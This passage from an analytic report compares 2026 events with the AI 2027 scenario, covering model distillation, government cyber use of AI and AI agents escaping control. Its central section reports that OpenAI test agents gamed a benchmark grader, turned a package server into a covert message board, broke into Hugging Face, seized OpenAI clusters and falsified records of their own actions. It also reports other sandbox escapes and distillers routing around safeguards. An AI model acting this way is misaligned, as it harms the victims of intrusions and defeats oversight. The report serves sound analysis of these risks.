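Ding's 2,000 pages help explain why. At two or three kilobytes per page of plain text, they would fit in about 5 megabytes, roughly a millionth of the size Dean assumed for a frontier model. The limits on outgoing data that slow the theft of model weights would not have noticeably delayed Ding.

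Research methods are also harder to protect because researchers have to share them to use them, while weights can stay on a few guarded servers. In their RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain these methods. The experts they consulted thought that human approaches, such as recruiting employees or exploiting careless ones, were highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to top states. Employees can also leak important ideas without any attack, for example in a conference talk.

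According to the report, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival with none of the past two years' improvements would need about eight times as much computing power to get the same result, so stealing them could help it as much as a large shipment of chips. The actual gain would be smaller, because rivals make some of the same discoveries themselves.

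The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know all of it. Google did restrict the secrets in the Ding case to employees whose work related to them. But the compartments seem to have been wide, since Ding worked on GPU software and was still able to take detailed designs for the TPU, a different chip.

Narrower compartments hinder the company as well as the thief, because a researcher who can't see a colleague's results may repeat a failed experiment. According to the RAND team, level 3 protection for insights adds formal classification of data and a programme to detect insider threats, and companies could probably do this without radical change. Levels 4 and 5 call for shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and companies may need the government's help to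 reach them. Dean's forecast that OpenBrain would still be at level 2 for secrets at the end of 2026 is consistent with these difficulties.

### How distillation copies a model

A company can also acquire some of a rival's ability by using the rival's product. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the "student", on the answers of a stronger one, the "teacher":

1. The developer collects a large set of tasks, such as programming problems or questions from its own customers.
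2. It sends the tasks to the teacher through customer accounts and saves the answers.
3. It discards the bad answers and turns the rest into training examples.
4. It trains the student on them. Each step of training adjusts the student's weights slightly, so that the teacher's answer becomes a more probable response to the same task.
5. It tests the student, finds its remaining weak points and collects more answers in those areas.

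With enough varied examples, the student learns to handle similar tasks it has not seen. The teacher's written reasoning is especially valuable because it contains every step, whereas the final answer to a hard problem may be a single number, which teaches the student very little about how to reach it. This is why AI companies hide or summarise much of their models' reasoning, and why distillers try to recover it.

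A distiller can buy the teacher model's answers as an ordinary customer, without breaking in, and the weights stay on the owner's servers. Restricting outgoing data and vetting employees therefore can't help. The owner has to work out which customers are collecting training data, and a distiller's request for help with a program can look just like anyone else's.

Distillation is also an ordinary technique that developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission, usually through fake accounts. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so Chinese companies have to disguise where their requests come from.

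Distilling another developer's model does not reveal its architecture or training methods, and still requires chips and a decent model to start from. It also provides only the text the teacher produced, whereas a developer distilling its own model can use the probabilities the teacher gave to every alternative word, which contain much more information per answer.

### Anthropic's figures

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025, and Google published a threat report on it in 2026. Anthropic made its first accusations in February 2026, and in September it accused seven Chinese companies of further distillation campaigns. It did not attribute the campaigns to the Chinese government. Anthropic gave the following totals for five of the companies.

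| Company | Period counted in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts, where Anthropic gave a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
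| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Anthropic called the Alibaba campaign the largest it had measured. The operators it linked to Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning on programming and other long tasks, and Anthropic said Alibaba used that reasoning to train three versions of its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved to another group.

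The totals cover periods of different lengths, so they exaggerate some of the differences. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day over three months, and DeepSeek about 860,000 a day over two weeks. Anthropic did not say whether DeepSeek kept up that rate for longer.

The number of exchanges also differs from the number of training examples. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June, but most were requests to tidy up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary assistant for its AI research. Some of these activities help a rival without copying the model.

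Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges as training data. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six a day per account, which would look like ordinary use. The Alibaba accounts averaged more than 800 requests a day each at the peak, although a programmer running several busy coding agents might reach a similar number.

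The relays accidentally exposed Chinese and Russian secrets to an American company. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thought was probably connected to China's military, uploaded surveillance records of a person in Chengdu. A request relayed by DeepSeek contained working logins for a Russian government database linked to the defence ministry. *AI 2027* describes secrets going almost entirely from American AI companies to China.

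A distiller may not need accounts of its own, as the cases of the remaining two companies show. Anthropic said SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It said MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, without disclosing the connection. Anthropic inferred that the purpose was to collect the conversations.

Nearly all of this relies on the account of Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused. Anthropic can see its own customers' requests and expressed high confidence in linking the campaigns to particular companies, but outsiders can't check that link. The White House made a similar but more general accusation, that China was distilling models on an industrial scale, and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web. That makes the practice more credible, but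 it doesn't independently confirm the count of 151 million.

### How much the copies gained

The volume of copying does not measure how much the student model improved. Anthropic wrote that in its own research, distillation greatly improved a model's programming, reasoning and use of tools with fewer exchanges than the accused companies had collected, but it published no scores or experimental details with that claim. A proper test would train the same student with and without Claude's answers, and only the accused companies could run it on their real models.

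The general progress of Chinese models doesn't settle the question either. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that commentators in June 2026 were impressed that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at long tasks. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic counted for Zhipu came too late to have contributed much to that model. Zhipu may have run earlier campaigns, or it may simply have trained a good model. Axios also quoted Pukar Hamal, the head of SecurityPal AI, who doubted that China had the advanced chips and data to compete at the frontier. If he is right, distillation would help Chinese companies stay close behind American ones but not overtake them.

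David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months that June. Dean assumed a similar lead of about six months for the end of 2026, but that figure doesn't depend on distillation, so the agreement between the two estimates is little evidence of how China kept up.

Zhipu's attempt to copy hacking skills is the clearest sign that distillers themselves valued the method. According to Anthropic, before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu built hacking puzzles from public lists of software flaws and collected solutions from another American company's top model. It had first tried Anthropic's Fable, but Fable's safeguards against hacking spoiled the results, so safeguards meant to stop criminals can also hinder distillation. Zhipu's employees then switched to models whose safeguards they thought were weaker, using Anthropic's Opus 4.6 mostly to grade the answers.

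Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, and Anthropic's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained on Claude's answers. Some hacking ability that Anthropic tried to control may therefore now be available to everyone, though the company did not estimate how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from copying Claude.

### Spies and customers

None of these court cases or company accusations, and none of the breaches that AI companies have disclosed, involves a state stealing a frontier model's weights. The scenario sets that theft in February 2027, so it predicts no public cases by December 2026.

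The public record partly supports *AI 2027* on stolen secrets. *AI 2027* was right that insiders could take valuable know-how and that companies would struggle to notice. In the best-proven case, Ding's, the secrets went to a start-up that hoped to sell to the Chinese government. Prosecutors have not shown that the government directed the theft or that he stole for its benefit. Successful spies would not appear in court records, so the lack of a proven case of state spying is weak evidence against the steady espionage in the story.

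Distillation is the larger gap in the scenario. The copying with the most detailed public figures was done through customer accounts, by people using false names and stolen payment cards. A reader pointed out this gap soon after publication, and the objection has held up well. The evidence for distillation is weaker in one respect than the evidence against Ding, because a jury examined his case and nobody outside Anthropic has publicly tested the company's figures.

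But distillation works only on a model that outsiders can use. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against its restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself in early 2027, so China could not have distilled it and would have needed a spy or a hacker. If American companies hold back more of their best models, as some began to do in 2026, Chinese companies will be able to distil fewer of them, which will give the Chinese state more reason to steal them.

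## AI companies' own agents that broke into outside systems

Keeping a model private can protect it from distillation, but the model might still escape on its own. For December 2026, Dean estimated a 1% chance that OpenBrain's best model would take over part of its company's computers, and a smaller chance that it would take over a whole cluster or copy itself to outside storage. He did not estimate the chance that an AI would break into a different company while its developer was testing it. Agents from at least three developers did that in 2026, and in the largest case OpenAI's agents also took over some of OpenAI's own servers.

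### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations published on 26 August. OpenAI described its own in a technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts and a copy of the messages they sent each other. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

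OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model must attack a piece of software using a particular flaw. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure everything the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone and without the internet. But the agents could all fetch software from the same internal package server, and they used it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

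| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note on the package server asking others for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet and used strangers' exposed Hugging Face logins | An OpenAI team noticed some of the activity |
| 26 June | Gained administrator control of the package server | The next day, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert and let the test continue |
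| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI found the compromise, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Got online again and set up a new message board | |
| 10 July | Found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed online and shared them | |
| 11 July | Ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | |
| 12 July | Gained administrator access to several of its clusters | |
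| 13 July | Lost their access | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | OpenAI responded to an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They went from the first server to administrator control of several clusters in less than 13 hours. They copied four private code repositories and parts of some private datasets, and collected logins for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. They also used an account on a storage service and another customer's rented computing space without permission.

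OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 of them found the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public. Some agents managed others. One, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active.

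### What the agents were after

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Agents with an impossible task and plenty of time left looked for ways to cheat.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out the answers the test expected. But they concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way, so they needed to make a false success look real. Some hoped that Hugging Face held the grader's code, or records of earlier tests that would show how the grader worked.

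Wijk and colleagues concluded that this interest in the grader was the main reason for the attack. They used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI labeled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labeled the grader as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators did not check these labels closely, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI put more emphasis on the search for solutions, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test.

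The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI did not use one that read transcripts, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. At least one declined to take part. One agent asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner, and another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that thought of alerting a person to what was going on, but none of them did.

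### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, contained it, reported it to the police and disclosed it without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face logins among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins, and its own investigation had found OpenAI's server name. The two companies' evidence matches, so this attribution is much firmer than Anthropic's link between GTG-1002 and the Chinese state.

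Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. Responders investigating the alert on 27 June had already linked it to agents using the package server as a message board. Incident response leaders did not understand how important this was, even after the server failed a week later. OpenAI accepted that some of the early signals could have led it to act sooner.

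OpenAI also said that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the case in detail, and nobody outside the company has checked it.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. This is reassuring for ordinary customers, who run one or a few agents at a time. But in a test as large as July's, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven attackers out of 700, and in July a few agents' discoveries drew in hundreds of others.

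The outside review had limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. The reviewers gave the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all their data was from 7 July or later. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their text, but they said they had marked any removal that was important to their conclusions. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and could not rule out that it had misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions, although the cases the reviewers found were small tests.

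These problems cast more doubt on the account of the agents' motives than on the main events, which Hugging Face detected independently. But the review stopped six days before the takeover of OpenAI's servers, so almost all the public evidence for the takeover comes from OpenAI.

### The takeover of OpenAI's own servers

The agents controlled the package server twice, from 26 June until OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and again from 13 July. On 19 July, one group broke out of its test environment and gained full control of the machine it was running on. In a separate run the same day, agents used material that the earlier attackers had left on the package server to regain administrator access. These agents ran on a different internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra. The agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords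 and keys.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. The agents gained control of the underlying machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Within hours, responders had removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down six programs they were running. OpenAI then wiped the machines it knew were affected and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage.

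OpenAI did not report any agent copying a model's weights. It locked down the weights of the research model and related models by 23 July and reported that it had shut down every job using them. Six days later it found another version still running. OpenAI didn't blame the agents for this, but it shows that the company had trouble tracking its own copies of a model it was trying to contain.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes him as saying that the agents broke into Hugging Face, then came back and took over a large part of OpenAI. OpenAI's account is narrower. The takeover came from test runs separate from the Hugging Face attack, partly with a different model. OpenAI described one compromised cluster and did not say what share of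 its computing power that was. It also did not report that agents had reached the machines that run the models, as opposed to the machines on which the models' agents carry out their tasks.

### Other cases in 2026

TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* explains that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during hacking tests and got into real organisations' systems without permission. One was the April break-in, which Anthropic took about three months to discover. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

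TechRadar separates the incidents into two groups. In the first, models exploited flaws to get past their isolation. In the second, a mistake left a route to the internet open, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. OpenAI's agents were in the first group, and Anthropic's were in the second, based on Anadolu Agency's description. Anthropic's cases are therefore weaker evidence that models can escape from a closed environment, but they are still evidence that the models could break into real companies.

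Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counted five cases in disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If Anthropic's three incidents count separately, OpenAI and Meta account for one each. The total is probably too low, because TechRadar reports more OpenAI cases involving outside companies' test environments. Cross also describes an AISI study in which agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. This rate is more informative than the companies' disclosures because AISI also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong.

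On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent, after losing its earlier context, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the cause was training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

A case from outside the AI companies shows how easily a victim can mistake an accident for an attack. In October, WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers, found that someone had taken customer records from an internal sales tool. It learned that this was an accident only because a security researcher came forward. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports the researcher's account that an AI agent had left its isolated test environment and reached WorkOS by accident. The agent used ARTEX,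 a security testing framework that a China-linked group had also used in real intrusions.

| Case | Broke into or acted on outside systems | Took over its operator's own servers | Copied itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, 8 to 13 July | Yes, Hugging Face and others | Yes, the package server | None reported |
| OpenAI agents, 19 July | None reported that day | Yes, a cluster in the research environment | None reported |
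| Anthropic's three incidents | Yes, three organisations | None known | None known |
| Meta's case | Yes | None known | None known |
| AISI's study | Yes, in 10 of 122 runs | None known | None known |
| OpenAI's email scripts | No, the agent never ran them | No | No |
| WorkOS, outside researcher's agent | Yes | None known | None known |

### Whether the forecast failed

Dean's percentages concern whether a company can still control the computers its AI runs on and whether the AI can leave them, so an agent breaking into another company does not count against them. A company that keeps that control can stop a misbehaving agent by ending its run. That may not be enough if the AI can run where nobody is watching or has a copy elsewhere.

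Of the three outcomes, only partial subversion, the takeover of part of the company's computers, came close to happening. Whether it did happen depends on which of Dean's definitions we use. His summary counts a takeover even if people are merely "unwitting", but the more detailed section later in the supplement requires that they be unable to regain control without shutting the machines down entirely.

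By the first definition, partial subversion probably happened. For more than a week from 26 June, agents could run their own commands on the package server without OpenAI knowing that they controlled it. A package server may not have enough computing power to count as substantial resources. The cluster they took on 19 July is a better example, but by then OpenAI had received an alert and was investigating.

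By the second definition, it did not happen, because OpenAI stopped the tests and deleted the agents' accounts remotely within hours, though the company later decided to rebuild the cluster. Full subversion did not happen either, since nobody had to intervene physically.

The July takeover would have been thirty times as likely if the right figure had been 30% instead of 1%, so by the first definition it is strong evidence that 1% was too low, although an event given a 1% chance can happen without the forecast being bad. Dean may have meant 1% for each attempt, since he introduces the figures as the AI's likelihood of success "in attempts" to take over its servers. In that case, 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The takeover would then not contradict the forecast, but the forecast would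 be much less reassuring than it looks.

Two assumptions behind the 3,000-hour figure did not hold in July. Dean's poll asked about a single AI in a data centre with SL4 security, and he did not model hundreds of agents sharing discoveries. Wijk and colleagues thought the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. A hacking horizon measured on one model would not include this effect. The research environment was also much less secure than the data centre in the poll. Many jobs shared one login to the package server, and no leading company claims SL4. So the takeover doesn't show that the models had a horizon close to the 3,000 hours that the people polled thought necessary.

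The forecast for self-exfiltration remains untested. No agent copied its own weights, but doing so would not have helped it pass ExploitGym, so this is weak evidence about whether one could. The agents had outside storage and a route to it, but the largest single file whose size OpenAI gave was 731 megabytes. A model of the size Dean assumed for the end of 2026 would be about 11,000 times larger.

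A panel of scientists set up by the United Nations defines loss of control more broadly. According to Hindustan Times, the panel's definition covers cases where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for about eight weeks after they first reached the internet, but it could stop them once it recognised the problem.

### Surviving outside the company

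The scenario's next milestone, set for January 2027, is Agent-2's ability to survive and copy itself after an escape. Deliberate tests are better evidence of such an ability than accidents.

AISI published such tests in April 2025 under the name RepliBench. They divide the ability into four parts: acquiring resources such as computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running. The best models of the time, now more than a year out of date, passed many of the separate tests, but AISI concluded that they were not yet a credible threat.

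The July agents did well at the first part, obtaining working logins, storage and computing space that belonged to other people. They also showed some persistence. When OpenAI rebuilt the package server, it wiped the message board, and agents set up a new one within about two days. The agents that regained control on 19 July used notes, tools and access that earlier ones had left behind. But no agent is known to have obtained its own weights or installed a model anywhere else.

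As a result, the agents still depended on OpenAI's computers. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs by accident. The attack had slowed considerably by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. An escaped Agent-2 would not have this weakness, because it would run on machines that OpenBrain could not switch off.

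## Governments' own use of AI for cyber operations

In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research in late 2026. After OpenBrain shows officials Agent-2 in February 2027, the administration moves AI from fifth to second on its list of priorities because of the model's value in cyberwarfare.

The US government moved sooner than AI 2027 predicted. The Pentagon signed its first large contracts with the leading AI companies in mid-2025. By April 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. But the Pentagon spent most of 2026 in a public dispute with Anthropic.

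### The Pentagon's contracts and its dispute with Anthropic

By July 2025 the Pentagon had announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's and OpenAI's were Other Transactions, the flexible kind of agreement that *AI 2027* had tentatively predicted. The early copy of *AI 2027* has the Pentagon begin contracting OpenBrain directly in late 2026, so it was right about the kind of agreement but more than a year late on the date. The current version instead has such contracts growing in late 2026, which is harder to test because the $200 million ceilings don't show how much the Pentagon spent.

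Bureaucracy seems to have been a smaller obstacle than AI 2027 predicted. The US military was already using Claude in classified systems before its dispute with Anthropic began, according to Al Jazeera reporting relayed by the Romanian newspaper Adevărul in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The work ran into trouble because the two sides disagreed over what the military could do with the model.

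According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes" when it renegotiated with Anthropic early in 2026, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. Neither exclusion covers breaking into foreign networks, the use of AI that most interests officials in *AI 2027*.

On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department the administration now calls the Department of War, barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two laws. He labelled the company a supply chain risk, a term the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts and got opposite results.

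| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | A defence statute about the risk that an "adversary" compromises a system | A 2018 procurement law about the risk that "any person" does |
| Court's view of the Pentagon's motive | Retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
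| Result | Unlawful; permanent injunction | Upheld by two votes to one |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The appeals court applied a law with a broader definition of risk, without rejecting the reasoning of Rita Lin, the judge in San Francisco. Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

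Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that two pieces of evidence persuaded the appeals court. Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation because it would break the company's terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation.

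Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery, both of which weaken the evidence. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. By this reasoning, a model trained to refuse some requests can be a security risk even if its developer means no harm.

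That is a very different worry from the one in *AI 2027*, where the government fears that a foreign state will steal the model. OpenBrain also takes care to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which is basically the only actor that could stop the company. Anthropic took the executive branch to court. In October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

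Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, still called Anthropic a supply chain risk on CNBC. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two exclusions Axios described, and the difference matters because battlefield software, unlike autonomous weapons, is ordinary military business.

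The Pentagon turned to OpenAI instead. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* reports that OpenAI added safety clauses to its deal after a public backlash and the Pentagon accepted them, which it describes as a sign that the fight with Anthropic was political. This is some evidence for Lin's view of the motive, though the clauses may have been weaker than those Anthropic wanted. The deal also suggests that the prediction of growing contracts could be right for the industry even though it was wrong for Anthropic.

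### What the military and the NSA did with the models

The strongest evidence is for office work. According to CPO Magazine, Michael has said that the Pentagon used Claude to condense large amounts of information into short reports for analysts and to plan logistics. He is a named official describing his own department, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the usefulness of a company he was trying to exclude. These uses fit "data analysis", which the scenario lists as a type of contract work.

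The evidence that Claude was used in combat operations is weaker. Al Jazeera reported that the military used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. CNBC reported that Anthropic's models supported US operations in the war with Iran even after the contract talks collapsed. CPO Magazine attributes similar reports about Iran to anonymous sources. None of these accounts shows that Claude did any hacking, and "support" could mean the same summaries and logistics.

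Evidence about governments' use of AI for cyber work comes mostly from anonymous sources. On 19 April 2026 Axios reported, citing two sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview while its parent department, the Pentagon, argued in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. One of the sources said that others in the department were using it too. Neither the NSA nor the Pentagon confirmed this, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, Reuters, 2026).

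Axios did not know how the NSA was using Mythos, but most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the NSA first used the model on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began exploring offensive uses.

The claim of offensive use comes from the Financial Times. People familiar with the arrangement told the paper that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt the model, and that it could help the agency get into networks in countries such as China or Iran. They did not know whether the engineers took part in live operations. Some retellings make stronger claims. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* adds "against China and Iran", but the article says only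 that the NSA could use Mythos there.

The NSA very probably had access to Mythos Preview, since Axios and the Financial Times both reported it from inside sources and the agency has good reason to want the model for its work. The agency likely used it for defence. Offensive use is plausible but unconfirmed, and there is no public evidence that the NSA used the model in any particular break-in.

Michael came closest to an official comment. In May he called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, because the model was especially good at finding and patching flaws. He described a defensive tool and did not mention the NSA. Asked in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he ruled out only "war activities" and anything Anthropic refused to allow.

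The NSA's British counterparts have said they can use Mythos Preview through AISI, according to Axios. AISI, a government body, tested that model and the Astra models with their hacking safeguards off and has published the results. The tests aren't evidence that British spies used either company's models against anyone.

If the NSA reports are right, US officials noticed what a frontier model could do for cyberwarfare about ten months earlier than officials in the scenario do. In *AI 2027*, the White House sends military and intelligence staff to join OpenBrain's security team after the theft of Agent-2. According to the Financial Times, company staff instead went into the agency to help it use the model.

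### Chinese military and intelligence use

Much less information is public about China, and much of it comes from Americans. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He gave no example of a system in service. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

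In June 2026 Axios reported that American officials and lawmakers feared China could use powerful AI for surveillance, hacking and military decisions. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought it "quite possible" that China had very good unpublished models. That is a good reason not to assume its published models are its best, but neither he nor the officials offered evidence of what China had.

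American companies' records, such as Anthropic's accounts of GTG-1002 and of the Moonshot customer with surveillance records from Chengdu, are better evidence of AI use by intelligence agencies. The companies' records don't cover any agency that runs a Chinese model on its own computers, so they probably overstate how much Chinese spies depend on American models.

### Whether hacking caused the first alarm

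On 17 April, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Amodei met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary to discuss the model's use in government. In May the Commerce Department announced that major companies would share unreleased models with the government for testing, but the announcement later disappeared from its website, according to Style Magazine's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*.

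The White House had also planned for Trump to sign an executive order on 20 May. He cancelled the ceremony hours before, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its developer shares it with other trusted partners, down from 90 days in the draft, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said the change would let companies comply without delaying their releases.

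The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) focuses on hacking and does not mention biological weapons. It directs several agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to be "covered frontier models". It also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes, and tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

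Scott Alexander's prediction that hacking would frighten people before bioterrorism therefore holds for the US government as well as for the companies. He was writing about alarm set off by a particular model, and the 2026 order followed one that its maker thought too dangerous to release. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, had already listed biological weapons among its concerns, but it dealt with a danger that officials foresaw.

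In June the leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months from dramatically speeding up cyber threats, Axios reported. In early December the NSA, CISA and the office of the national cyber director issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, eight technology companies joined the US government in urging a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption, though the details were not yet clear.

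Alexander's predictions about the politics did less well.

- He expected "intense pressure" for the government to step in. There was pressure, but the order asks for cooperation and rules out any mandatory licence for publishing a model.
- He expected limits on open models, but the order leaves publication alone.
- He thought fear of Chinese hackers would hurt people who want to pause AI. Trump did give competition with China as his reason for weakening the draft order.
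- On Astral Codex Ten he also guessed that AI companies would end up regulated somewhat like uranium miners. The harshest step the government took against one of them, the Pentagon's ban, punished Anthropic for restricting its model too much.

### What the government asked of AI companies

In the scenario, the President adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract in February 2027. The American measures of 2026 require less, and most of their requirements are of a different kind.

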